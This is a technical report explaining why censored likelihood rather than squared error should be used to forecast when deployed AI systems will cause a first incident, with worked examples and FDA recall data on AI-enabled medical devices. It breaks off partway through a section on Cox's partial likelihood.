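# Censored likelihood or squared error for forecasting when deployed AI systems will cause incidents

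## Forecasting a first incident when most systems have had none

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death or a machine's breakdown. Forecasting when a deployed AI system will first cause an incident is the same kind of problem, but it is awkward because most of the systems a forecaster can learn from have caused no incident yet. For those systems, the forecaster knows only that the time to first incident is longer than the time they have run so far.

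To forecast from such records, an analyst trains a model by adjusting its parameters to make some measure of error, the loss, as small as possible on past systems. The most familiar loss is squared error, the average over systems of the squared gap between predicted and recorded incident times. It needs a recorded time for every system, so the analyst must either drop systems that have had no incident or use their running time in place of the missing figure. A censored likelihood instead measures how probable the model makes everything on record, including the fact that a given system ran for two years without an incident. The choice between the two can change the forecast completely when only one system in twenty has had an incident, though it would hardly matter if nearly all had.

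*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) uses coma patients to explain why an analysis should keep the cases in which the event hasn't happened yet. Patients who have not woken may have highly abnormal brain activity, and an analyst who discards them discards the evidence that abnormal activity delays waking. Similarly, AI systems that have had no incidents may have narrower tasks or closer supervision, and a model fitted without them cannot account for those differences.

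### Terms, with ten systems as an example

A deployed system is an AI system that people have begun to use for its real purpose. Scan-reading software, for example, is deployed from the day a hospital's radiologists switch it on. The forecaster decides whether a major update counts as a new system with a new starting date, and has to apply the same rule to every system in the data.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it*. It is any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. For example, a driverless car causes an incident if it hits a cyclist, but not if it runs a red light on an empty street. The OECD calls the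 second kind of event, where harm was plausible but did not occur, an "AI hazard". From here on, this report uses "hazard" only in its statistical sense, defined below.

Suppose an operator deploys ten AI systems and tracks each for two years. Three cause a first incident, at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 years. These times average one year, but the other seven systems run for the full two years without an incident.

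The incident time, T, is the time from a system's deployment to its first incident. For the earliest of the three incidents, T is 0.5 years. The follow-up, C, is how long a system has been observed when data collection ends, which here is two years. A system that is still incident-free at the end of its follow-up is right-censored. Seven of the ten systems are right-censored, and the operator knows only that T is greater than two years for each of them. For each system, the records hold the smaller of T and C and a mark showing which one it is.

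Most methods also assume independent censoring, meaning that among systems with the same known features, the length of follow-up gives no information about the incident time. This assumption holds when every system's records stop on one date fixed in advance, but it fails if the operator retires systems that have started to look dangerous.

Four functions describe the incident time, and all of them carry the same information in different forms.

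The survival function S(t) is the probability that a system has had no incident by time t. Eight of the ten systems went one year without an incident and seven went two years, so we estimate S(1) as 0.8 and S(2) as 0.7.

The density f(t) is the probability per unit of time that the first incident happens at time t. One system in ten had its first incident during the second year, at 1.5 years, so the density averages about 0.1 per year over that year.

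The hazard h(t) is the incident rate at time t among the systems still incident-free then. Only eight systems entered the second year incident-free and one of them had an incident, so the hazard is about 1 in 8, or 0.125 per year. (Slightly more, strictly, since one of the eight leaves the count halfway through.) The density has all ten systems in its denominator and the hazard only the survivors, hence

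h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard summed over time from 0 to t. Since f(t) is the rate at which S(t) falls, the hazard equals minus the slope of log S(t), and summing it from the start, where S(0) = 1, gives H(t) = −log S(t), or

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

For the ten systems, H(2) = −log 0.7, or about 0.36. H can exceed 1, unlike a probability. When H = 1, about 37% of systems have still had no incident.

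Chen explains that any one of these functions determines the other three, so a model can predict whichever is most convenient. Many models predict the hazard because it can rise or fall freely as long as it stays above zero, while a survival function must start at 1 and never increase.

### Which clock, and from when

"Time" in these definitions can be measured in units of use as well as in days. A chatbot that holds 100 conversations a day and another that holds 100,000 may each cause a first incident after six months. Their incident times are equal in days but differ by a factor of a thousand in conversations. For a driverless car, the natural measure might be miles. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, point out that an aircraft has an age, a total of flight hours and a number of landings, and that none of these need be the one right scale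 for its reliability. A forecaster can also combine scales. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2007) gives the example of a motor vehicle whose mechanical ageing depends on both time and mileage. A combined scale works well if two vehicles with the same value on it face the same risk, whatever their mix of months and miles.

For AI systems, counting uses until the first incident seems better than counting days when each use carries its own small chance of harm. Days make more sense if the danger comes from outside, for instance from attackers who need time to study a system or from conditions that come to differ from those in the training data. In practice, forecasters outside the company running the system seldom have usage counts, so they use days.

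Calendar date is another possible time scale, but it can mislead. Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues (2026), in *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications*, studied 29,607 elderly fracture patients in German hospitals to see whether patients fared differently after their hospital was certified in geriatric trauma care. When time was counted from admission, the hazard of death after certification was 1.04 times the hazard before it, a difference consistent with chance (95% interval 0.99 to 1.10). When the same data were analysed by calendar date, the ratio was 1.13 (1.04 to 1.23), which made certification look harmful.

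The result came from the timing of admissions. The risk of death is highest just after admission and then declines. Patients from before certification had entered hospital earlier, so on any date when both groups were under observation, the earlier group was further past its period of highest risk. When the researchers paired patients admitted on the same date, the ratio was 0.99. Comparing an old model version with its successor by calendar date risks the same mistake if incidents cluster in the weeks after release.

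The effects of age and calendar date can also be hard to separate, even for an analyst who wants to account for both. Hard drives in a data centre age as the years pass, while operators keep adding newer drive models. In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of one storage company's fleet, different statistical models of ageing and calendar time disagree by up to 18 percentage points on the share of drives that survive fifteen years. Separating the two effects is unlikely to be easier for AI systems, which their makers replace far faster.

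Measuring the time to a first incident also requires a starting point. Chen insists that it be the same kind of event for every case, such as admission to intensive care, even though the dates differ. For an AI system, it could be public release, first sale or first use, which may be months apart.

The end of the interval is also poorly defined. Records of AI incidents often carry two dates, one for the start of the harm and one for the record itself. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the record date is later by a median of 117 days, and the gap is more than 485 days for a quarter of the incidents with both dates. Among the ten systems, a delay of 117 days would move the incident at 0.5 years to 0.82 years. A delay of 485 days would move the incident at 1.0 years past the end of the follow-up, so that system would appear to have had no incident.

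### What a forecast can consist of

The simplest forecast is a single time, such as "this system will have its first incident after 3.2 years". That time can be the median, when the survival function S(t) falls to one half, or the mean, which is the area under the whole curve. The curve for the ten systems is still at 0.7 when the records stop, so the median is somewhere after two years. To estimate either the median or the mean, the analyst must assume a shape for the unobserved part of the curve, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

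*Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) classifies the alternatives by the questions they can be used to answer. Its examples are medical, but the classification applies directly to AI incidents.

A risk score ranks systems by how soon each is expected to cause an incident, with higher scores meaning sooner. That is enough for an inspector who can visit only the five riskiest systems this month. But the score is not a probability, so the inspector can't tell from it whether even the riskiest system is likely to cause an incident this year.

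A forecast can give the probability that a system will have its first incident within a fixed period. The Gail model does this for breast cancer, estimating a woman's chance of developing it within five years. An insurer who writes one-year policies on AI systems would need only the one-year probability. But a five-year probability cannot be converted into a one-year probability without knowing how the hazard changes over the five years.

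A full survival distribution gives S(t) at every t, and with it the probability for any horizon, the median and the mean. The distribution may describe a whole group or a single case, and the difference can be large. Among 128 patients with advanced stomach cancer in Haider and colleagues' example, half survived eleven months. A model that took account of age, blood tests and other details gave two of these patients medians of 20.2 and 2.6 months, and both died close to the predicted time. (Two patients chosen as an illustration prove little about accuracy, of course.)

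The choice of loss depends partly on the type of forecast needed. Squared error gives one predicted time per system. A censored likelihood requires a model that supplies the density f(t) for systems that have had an incident and the survival probability S(t) for those that haven't, so it gives a full distribution over incident times.

### The nearest real case: AI-enabled medical devices

Public databases of AI incidents give an incomplete view of underlying risk, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They also leave out systems that never had an incident. Survival analysis needs those systems too, with a starting date for each. Data on medical devices in the United States come closest to meeting this requirement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, with dates, and a separate database of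 recalls. Two groups of researchers have linked the list to the recall database.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, studied all 903 devices on the FDA's list up to 31 August 2024. About three quarters (692) were for radiology, and 664 were software only. Nearly all (877) came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and need not test it on patients. Manufacturers later recalled 43 of the devices, and the researchers recorded which ones and when.

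*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turned this collection into a survival dataset. It follows each device from FDA authorisation, the earliest in November 1995, until recall or 31 August 2024, whichever came first. The 43 recalls came after a median of 458 days, with the middle half between 263 and 1,092 days. The other 860 devices, 95% of the total, are right-censored.

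Ren and colleagues fitted these data with a Weibull model, in which the hazard follows a power of time. The hazard falls with age if the shape parameter α is below 1, stays constant if α equals 1, and rises if α is above 1. A device's characteristics multiply its hazard by a fixed factor. The researchers used Bayesian fitting, which starts with a probability distribution over the unknown parameters and updates it with the data. Because there were so few recalls and more than thirty candidate characteristics, they chose a starting distribution that pulls weak effects towards zero.

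The clearest result is that devices combining software with equipment had 4.45 times the recall hazard of software alone (95% interval 1.92 to 10.66). The paper leads with a much less certain finding, that devices with missing information on clinical studies were more prone to recall. The ratio is 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52 that includes no effect and even a protective one. Devices named in European manufacturers' safety notices also had a higher hazard, but the model records a notice as present or absent over the whole period, so one issued after the recall counts the same as one issued before. That is acceptable in a study of associations, but a forecaster on the day of deployment can't know whether a notice will be issued later.

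The article does not state the fitted shape α, but we can estimate it from the predicted risks. A typical device with a clinical study and no safety reports has an estimated 0.31% chance of recall by day 30 and 3.69% by day 365. In a Weibull model, the cumulative hazard H(t) grows as t to the power α. Here it grows by a factor of 12.1 while time grows by a factor of 12.2, so α is almost exactly 1 and the hazard is nearly constant.

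In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices from the FDA's list to its recall database in the second half of November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving only 60 devices. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, they estimated that 96.6% of devices remain recall-free at one year, 93.5% at three and 91.8% at five. This method finds the share of devices under observation at each recall date that were not recalled, and multiplies the shares from successive dates. It assumes no particular shape for the survival curve.

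Converting these percentages with H(t) = −log S(t) gives a hazard of about 3.5% a year in the first year after clearance, 1.6% a year over the next two years, and 0.9% a year over the two after that. A Weibull curve through the one-year and five-year figures would have a shape parameter near 0.56, well below 1, the value for a constant hazard.

Both results could be right, because Lee and colleagues' curve pools all devices, whereas the Weibull shape describes a device with given characteristics. If some devices have a high constant hazard and others a low one, the high-hazard devices tend to be recalled first, and the pooled rate falls even though no single device becomes safer. 43 recalls may also be too few to estimate the shape reliably. The two studies' counts differ by seventeen recalled devices, although the studies closed less than three months apart and the rates just given would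 add fewer than ten in that time. Differences in how the researchers matched recalls to devices probably explain some of the gap.

Lee and colleagues' figures also show that raw counts understate risk. The 60 recalled devices are 6.3% of the 950, but the estimated risk of at least one recall within five years is 8.2%, because many devices on the list were too new to have run for five years. A forecaster would err far more by reading the 458-day median in Ren and colleagues' data as the time at which a device can expect a recall, because that median covers only the 43 devices that had one. Lee and colleagues estimate that more than nine in ten devices go five years without a recall.

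The average follow-up stays short because new devices keep being added. The FDA's list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). About 44% of the 1,614 were added after Windecker and colleagues compiled their list of 903 devices.

Finally, a recall is only a proxy for an incident. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as a manufacturer's correction or removal of a device that violates FDA law. New labels, adjusted settings and inspections can all qualify, and the mildest class of recall covers products unlikely to cause any health problem. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves. Recalls and harm can therefore each occur without the other, and Ren and colleagues' data contain many possible cases of both. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices,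 they found no matching problem report in either of the two safety databases they searched, and 56 of the 77 devices with reports never had a recall.

A recall of an AI-enabled device need not involve the AI. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 such recalls by stated cause. Software design was the most common cause, with 68 recalls (42%), but other causes included manufacturing process control, labelling and mixed-up components. Some faults in the AI are also missing from these data, because Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that no one had labelled as recalls.

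The dates have the same weakness. Recalls often take a long time to begin, so the recorded time tends to be longer than the time to the first harm, if there was any. Both studies also count time from FDA authorisation, which may be well before the first hospital uses the device. A device that sits unsold for a year therefore adds a year of recall-free time to the data, even though it was not used on any patients that year.

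## What squared error learns from the observed times

Suppose an analyst has to forecast the same number, m, for every system. Minimizing squared error means choosing the m that makes the sum of (t − m)² over the recorded times t as small as possible. Setting the slope of that sum to zero shows that this m is the mean of the recorded times. A model that also uses the systems' features estimates a separate mean for each kind of system. However, most systems have no incident time to include in these means.

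If the analyst drops the seven incident-free systems among the ten, the remaining times are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 years, and the forecast is their mean, 1.0 year. If the analyst instead records an incident for each of those seven systems at the end of its two years of follow-up, the ten times add up to 17 years and the forecast is 1.7 years.

More data of the same kind would not repair either forecast. Dropping the incident-free systems estimates E[T | T ≤ C], the average incident time among systems whose incident came before the end of their follow-up. Ausset, Clémençon and Portier (2019), in *Empirical Risk Minimization under Random Censorship*, derive this for a model with features x. As the data grow, the best forecast under this loss approaches

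E[T · 1{T ≤ C} | x] / P(T ≤ C | x),

where 1{T ≤ C} equals 1 for a system with an observed incident and 0 otherwise. The true mean, E[T | x], can be far larger.

If we enter follow-up time as the incident time for systems with no recorded incident, squared error estimates E[min(T, C)], the average incident-free time on record. When all systems have the same follow-up, this is the restricted mean, which is sometimes useful. Systems like these ten average about 1.7 incident-free years in their first two. Reading 1.7 years as the time to the first incident is a mistake, because the figure cannot exceed two years however safe the systems are.

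Deleting the incident-free systems also removes any record that they existed, which turns censored data into truncated data, where some cases are missing altogether. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard survival models, too, give biased results on truncated data.

### The size of the error under a constant hazard

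A constant hazard λ makes the arithmetic easy. The survival function is S(t) = exp(−λt), the density is f(t) = λ exp(−λt), and the true mean is 1/λ. If every system has follow-up c, the probability of seeing its incident is 1 − exp(−λc), so

E[T | T ≤ c] = ∫₀ᶜ t λ exp(−λt) dt / (1 − exp(−λc)).

Integration by parts turns the numerator into (1 − exp(−λc))/λ − c exp(−λc), and dividing gives

E[T | T ≤ c] = 1/λ − c / (exp(λc) − 1).

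For the other method, the average is the area under S(t) up to c, which is (1 − exp(−λc))/λ. The table gives both averages for four cases, with times in years.

| Hazard per year | Follow-up | True mean | Incident-free systems dropped | Follow-up entered as incident time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 0.97 | 1.81 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 20 | 0.98 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

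Both methods give answers that depend mostly on the length of follow-up. When λc is small, incidents fall almost evenly over the observation period, so their average time is near its middle. The formula for dropped systems is then close to c/2 − λc²/12, and the hazard λ affects only the small second term.

In the first two rows, one kind of system is twice as safe as the other, but the forecasts differ by less than 0.02 years. An analyst would need about 9,600 incidents from each kind before that gap reached twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). The share of systems with an incident, which is lost when the analyst drops the incident-free systems, distinguishes the two kinds with far less data. It is 18% for the riskier kind and 9.5% for the safer kind, and that difference reaches twice its standard error with about 130 systems of each.

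In principle, the analyst could work backwards from the average observed incident time to the hazard if the hazard is constant and the follow-up is known. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this average falls steadily as the hazard rises, so each average matches only one hazard. But the three incidents among the ten systems average 1.0 year, the middle of the two-year follow-up, which matches a hazard of zero. That would mean these systems never cause incidents, although three of the ten already have.

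### Why newer systems look more dangerous

Suppose a developer released one generation of a model two years ago and the next a year ago, and systems built on either have a hazard of 0.1 per year. An analyst who dropped the incident-free systems would forecast a first incident at 0.97 years for the old generation and 0.49 for the new. The new one would look twice as dangerous only because it was released more recently. Even if its hazard were a tenth of the old one's, the forecast would be 0.50 years. Keeping the incident-free systems and entering their follow-up time as an incident time gives 1.81 years for the old generation and about one year for the new, with either hazard for the new one. Under both methods, an analyst checking whether model generations are becoming safer would wrongly conclude that the new one is more dangerous.

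A graph that circulated in 2015 misled people about musicians in the same way. It plotted average age at death by genre, and for rap and hip-hop the figure was about 30, half that of most other genres. Calling Bullshit's *Musicians and mortality*, a case study from a course on misleading uses of data, explains that rap was less than forty years old, so the rappers who had died had necessarily died young. The Washington Post nevertheless reported the ages as life expectancies. (The researcher behind the graph, Dianna Kenny, knew of the problem and corrected for it in her scholarly work.)

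Rapid growth in deployment makes the error worse. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate incubation periods during an outbreak, because people infected last week are in the data only if they fell ill quickly. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) explains that this makes the estimated delay too short, and that the bias is especially serious while cases grow exponentially, because recent infections then make up so much of the data.

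The same reasoning gives a formula for AI systems. If deployments have long grown at a rate r per year, the number of systems with at least t years of follow-up falls with t as exp(−rt). With a constant hazard λ, the density of the recorded incident times is then proportional to exp(−λt) exp(−rt), and their mean is 1/(λ + r). When deployments double every year, r is 0.69, and the recorded times average 1.26 years for a hazard of 0.1 and 1.35 years for a hazard of 0.05. If deployments doubled every six months instead, the average for a hazard of 0.1 would fall to 0.67 years, although no system had become more dangerous. Using the follow-up time as the incident time for systems that have had no incident doesn't fix this, because it gives the same averages here.

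This bias may affect a published comparison of medical devices. Lee and colleagues report that 79 of the 182 recalls of AI-enabled devices (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. They note that devices cleared after 2022 had limited follow-up. Any recall of a recently cleared device is necessarily an early one, so some of the difference in rates could appear even if AI-enabled devices were no more prone to early failure.

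A squared-error model trained only on the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data would make much larger errors, predicting a recall within a few years for nearly every device. It also couldn't learn that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices combining software with equipment but only 2.1% of the software-only ones, because its training data would contain only the time to each recall.

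### Penalising only forecasts that are too short

Some researchers have kept squared error but changed how it treats cases without an event. If a system has run for two years without an incident, a forecast of one year is certainly wrong, while a forecast of ten years may be right. A one-sided loss penalises the first and leaves the second alone. For a single forecast m it is

Σ (t − m)² + w Σ max(0, c − m)²,

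where the first sum runs over systems with an incident, the second over incident-free systems, and w is a weight that the analyst chooses. *CausalDeepCENT* (2022) credits the idea to a 2019 paper by Jing and colleagues. Jia and Jeong (2022), in *DeepCENT*, combined this loss with a second one that rewards putting cases in the right order. Rahat and Kharazian, in *SurvLoss* (2024), used absolute error in place of squared error and left any incident-free case with a long enough forecast out of the average altogether.

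If a system has run for two years without an incident and an analyst records two years as its incident time, squared error gives a ten-year forecast a penalty of (10 − 2)² = 64. This pushes a model towards short forecasts for the safest systems. The one-sided loss fixes this by setting the penalty for that forecast to zero.

But it still does not identify the mean. On the ten systems, the best single forecast is

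m = (3 + 14w) / (3 + 7w).

The prediction is 1.0 year when w is 0, 1.7 years when w is 1 and 1.96 years when w is 10, and it never exceeds two years, whatever the weight. With equal weights (w = 1), the one-sided loss thus gives the same answer as entering the follow-up time as an incident time. Jia and Jeong choose w by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. Cross-validation cannot show which w is right, because the incident-free cases in the held-out part also have unknown event times.

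A model with features can forecast more than two years for some systems, but the data do not determine how much more. Suppose none of the systems with narrow tasks has had an incident. For these systems, forecasts of three, ten and a thousand years all have a penalty of zero. The model's forecast then depends on its starting values, or on how closely its forecasts for similar systems have to agree.

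The published results do not remove this doubt. Rahat and Kharazian trained a neural network on data from Scania trucks, of which 2,272 had a failed component and 21,278 did not. They kept only 500 of the trucks without failures because, they report, the loss would otherwise fall to zero in almost every batch of training data. That cut the censored share from 90% to 18% and removed most of the evidence that failures are rare. Their network had an average error of 50.3, against 60.8 for one trained on failed trucks alone. On simulated aircraft engines, the errors were 29.5 and 39.1. However, both tests measured error with the one-sided loss itself, which favours the network trained to minimise it. Comparing predictions with the simulated engines' true failure times, which were available, would have been a fairer test.

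The simulations in *DeepCENT* used true event times, with 10%, 40% or 70% of cases censored. The method beat a Weibull regression, which is fitted with a censored likelihood. But the simulated risks depended on the squares of the features, and the regression allowed only straight-line effects, so the result is little evidence about which loss is better. On real data from 144 breast cancer patients, about 67% of them censored, Jia and Jeong report a mean squared error of 0.72 for their method and 16.0 for the regression, but they could compute it only over patients with an observed event. The forecast that minimises such an error is again E[T | T ≤ C], so the measure penalises a model for predicting the long times that are probably right for most of the censored patients.

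One-sided errors are also used to score finished models, and they can mislead there too. Haider and colleagues warn that these errors favour models that overestimate survival, and *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) adds that with very heavy censoring, a model can score extremely well by overestimating every time. Suppose 1,000 systems are followed for two years and 50 of them have an incident, at one year on average. With a constant hazard, the true mean time to an incident is about 39 years. Forecasting that mean for every system gives a one-sided absolute error of 1.9 years, which is worse than the 0.45 years from forecasting ten years or the 0.05 from forecasting two. *EnSurv* (2026), on the survival of transplanted kidneys, still includes both the one-sided error and the absolute error on observed events alone among its measures.

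### When plain squared error is good enough

Squared error is simple, and almost any regression software can minimise it. Its forecasts are in years and need no explanation. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, since an average estimates the mean whatever the shape. If every incident is on record, no times have to be dropped or filled in, and squared error estimates E[T].

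Squared error remains sound when very nearly every incident is on record. Under a constant hazard, entering the follow-up time of each incident-free system as its incident time makes the forecast too short by exactly the share of systems still incident-free, so the forecast is 10% too short if one system in ten is incident-free. Leaving those systems out instead makes it 26% too short, and still nearly 5% too short when only one system in a hundred is incident-free. At a hazard of 0.1 per year, it takes 23 years for nine systems in ten to have an incident and 46 years for 99 in a hundred.

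Experiments on machines show the same convergence. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rahat, Kharazian and colleagues varied the length of a simulated study of aircraft engines so that the censored share ran from 66% down to 1%. They compared dropping the censored cases, entering the end of the study as the failure time, and using survival models. Dropping the censored cases was worst on average. With random forests, it gave an error of 44.4 operating cycles, against 40.2 for entering the end of the study and 38.7 for the survival version. All the methods gave similar results once few cases were censored.

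On real turbochargers from Volvo trucks, the random forest that used the end of the study did slightly better than the survival version. But the sensor readings in these datasets track wear, and a third of the failures occurred within even the shortest engine study. Among AI-enabled medical devices, where only one in twenty has had a recall, the same method would predict little more than how long each device had been followed.

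The bias's effect on accuracy also depends on the model. Ausset and colleagues tested both plain methods and a weighted squared error that corrects for censoring on data from cancer patients, 18% of whom were censored. With linear regression, the typical error was 3.9 years after dropping the censored patients, 5.0 years after entering their follow-up time as the event time, and 3.2 years with the weights. With a support vector machine, which is more flexible, all three errors were about 2.8 years. Ausset and colleagues also note that when observed events are very scarce, entering the follow-up time can be more accurate than less biased methods because it uses all the records.

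Heavy censoring does not always make a model trained only on observed failures much less accurate. *RULSurv* (Lillelund, Pannullo and colleagues, 2024) compared five survival models with a linear regression that used only the observed failures to predict when ball bearings would fail. With 25% censoring, the regression did worse than all five at each of three loads. With 75%, it beat one of them at every load and another at two. Its error at the highest load rose only from 18.5 to 19.7 minutes, probably because the researchers applied the censoring at random to bearings whose failure times they knew, which left some long-lived bearings among the observed failures. A developer could get comparable data by running AI systems in simulation until each one fails. But if systems have been in real use for only two years, no observed incident time can exceed two years.

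## The censored likelihood

The censored likelihood is the probability a model assigns to everything on record, including time without incidents. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that make this probability as large as possible.

A system with its first incident at time t contributes the density f(t). A system still incident-free at the end of its follow-up c contributes the survival probability S(c). If one system's incident does not affect another's, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these terms:

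L = ∏ f(t) × ∏ S(c),

where the first product runs over systems with an incident and the second over systems without one. Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, give this as the usual way to fit a survival model whose distribution has a fixed shape and a few unknown numbers.

Software usually minimises the negative logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum. Since f(t) = h(t) S(t) and S(t) = exp(−H(t)), the loss for one system is

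H(t) − log h(t) with an incident at t, and H(c) without one.

Every system adds its cumulative hazard to the loss, so predicting a low hazard during incident-free time reduces the loss. Systems that had an incident also add −log h(t), which is smaller when the predicted hazard at the time of the incident is higher.

### Why the follow-up distribution drops out

Follow-up partly determines what the records contain, but it does not appear in L because of independent censoring. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) gives the argument for discrete time, and the same argument works in continuous time.

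Let g(c) be the density of follow-up, and G(t) the probability that follow-up lasts at least until t. The records show an incident at t only if the incident happens then and follow-up lasts that long. Under independent censoring the probability of both is the product f(t) G(t). Similarly, the records show a system incident-free at c only if T is greater than c and follow-up ends at c, which has probability S(c) g(c). Multiplying over all systems and collecting terms gives

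[∏ f(t) × ∏ S(c)] × [∏ G(t) × ∏ g(c)].

The second bracket involves only follow-up. Provided that the two distributions share no parameters, it has the same value whatever the hazard of incidents, and the analyst can ignore it. (Without independent censoring the very first step fails, because the probability of both events is no longer a product.)

Squared error on the observed times has no such property, since its answer depends on C.

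### The ten systems under a constant hazard

Under a constant hazard λ, an incident at t contributes λ exp(−λt) and an incident-free system contributes exp(−λc). The ten systems had three incidents in a combined 17 years of incident-free running (17 system-years), so the likelihood is

L = λ³ exp(−17λ),

and its logarithm is 3 log λ − 17λ. Setting the slope, 3/λ − 17, to zero gives λ = 3/17, or 0.176 per year. The mean time to a first incident is then 17/3, about 5.7 years, and the chance of an incident within two years is 1 − exp(−0.353), or 30%. Three of the ten systems did have one within two years.

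Treating the follow-up time as an incident time gave a mean of 1.7 years, which is 17 system-years divided by ten systems. The censored likelihood divides the same 17 system-years by three incidents, which gives 5.7 years. Under a constant hazard, the two methods differ only in this divisor. The records are about 30 times less probable under a mean of 1.7 years than under a mean of 5.7 years, and about 6,600 times less probable under the 1.0-year mean that results from dropping the incident-free systems.

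The censored likelihood removes a bias, but three incidents are still too few to estimate the hazard precisely. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.55 per year, so the mean time to an incident could be anywhere from 1.8 to 18 years.

The censored likelihood removes the apparent extra danger of newer systems. If 100 systems come from a generation released two years ago and 100 from one released a year ago, all with a hazard of 0.1 per year, then on average the older ones will have had 18.1 first incidents in 181 incident-free years, and the newer ones 9.5 in 95. Dividing incidents by time gives 0.1 per year for both generations, whereas squared error on the observed times made the newer one look twice as dangerous.

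### When there have been no incidents

Suppose instead that all ten systems had run for two years without an incident. Dropping the incident-free systems would leave no data. The censored likelihood would be exp(−20λ), which is largest at λ = 0. At that rate the systems would never cause an incident, a forecast that is hardly credible after only 20 system-years.

An upper bound is more useful. The analyst looks for the hazard at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

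exp(−λ × total time) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / total time.

With no incidents in 20 system-years, the 95% upper bound on the hazard is 0.15 per year. At any higher hazard, this record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The data are therefore compatible with a mean time to incident as short as 6.7 years, and with a 26% chance of an incident in the next two years.

An operator needs 300 system-years without an incident to bring the bound down to 0.01 per year. A hundred systems could accumulate them in three years, and 3,600 systems could do so in a month. These two records give the same bound only under the assumption of a constant hazard, and a month of operation doesn't show what happens in the second year.

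### How squared error and the censored likelihood differ

To set squared error against likelihood is slightly misleading, because squared error is itself a likelihood. If incident times follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the loss for a system with an incident at t is

−log f(t) = (t − m)² / (2σ²) + log σ + a constant.

With σ fixed, the m that minimises the sum of these terms also minimises squared error. Squared error therefore differs from the censored likelihood calculated above in two ways. It has no term for incident-free systems, and it assumes a normal distribution instead of a constant hazard.

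A model from economics lets us change one of these at a time. James Tobin introduced it in "Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables" (Econometrica, 1958). According to Amemiya's *Tobit Models*, Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods and wanted a regression that accounted for the fact that spending cannot be negative. *Limited Dependent Variables*, an econometrics appendix, gives the example of car purchases in one year, where buyers spend varying amounts and everyone else spends zero. It notes that ordinary least squares is inconsistent in most models of this kind, meaning that more data will not bring the estimate to the true value, and that economists routinely use maximum likelihood instead.

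Tobin's data pile up at a lower limit and incident times at an upper one, the end of follow-up, but the method is the same. An incident contributes the normal loss above. An incident-free system contributes

−log S(c) = −log[1 − Φ((c − m)/σ)],

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. For the ten systems this likelihood is largest at m = 2.64 and σ = 1.34. The table compares the resulting mean incident times, in years, with those from the earlier methods.

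| Assumed distribution | Incident-free systems dropped | Follow-up entered as incident time | Censoring term included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Constant hazard | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

Without the censoring term, the normal and exponential (constant-hazard) models both forecast the average of the times supplied, so switching from squared error to an exponential model while still dropping the incident-free systems doesn't change the forecast. With the term, both forecasts move past the end of follow-up, and the choice of distribution matters a great deal. The two models give similar probabilities of an incident within the two years covered by the data, 32% for the normal and 30% for the exponential. Their means differ by a factor of two because most of each distribution lies beyond the second year.

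Neither mean is right by default, but the normal distribution is clearly flawed here because it puts a 2.5% probability on an incident before deployment. Analysts can avoid this by applying the normal distribution to the logarithm of the time, which gives the log-normal model.

Tobin's term also pushes a single forecast past the end of follow-up, which the one-sided loss could not do. The term is still 0.69 when the forecast equals the follow-up, and it shrinks gradually as the forecast gets longer. The forecast lengthens until any further decrease in the term would be offset by the added loss on the three observed incidents.

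That balance depends on σ, the spread of incident times. The best forecast is 2.4 years with σ fixed at 1 and 3.2 years with σ fixed at 2. Under ordinary squared error, σ has no effect on the forecast, but with censoring the model has to estimate σ as well as the mean incident time.

### Cox's partial likelihood

Many survival models use a different criterion, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972 and which also goes by the name of likelihood. In Cox's model a system with features x has the hazard

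h(t) = h₀(t) exp(s(x)),

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard common to all systems and s(x) is a risk score. (The model thus assumes proportional hazards: the ratio between two systems' hazards is the same at all times.) Cox left the baseline unspecified, so the analyst cannot write down f(t) or S(c), and the full likelihood is out of reach.

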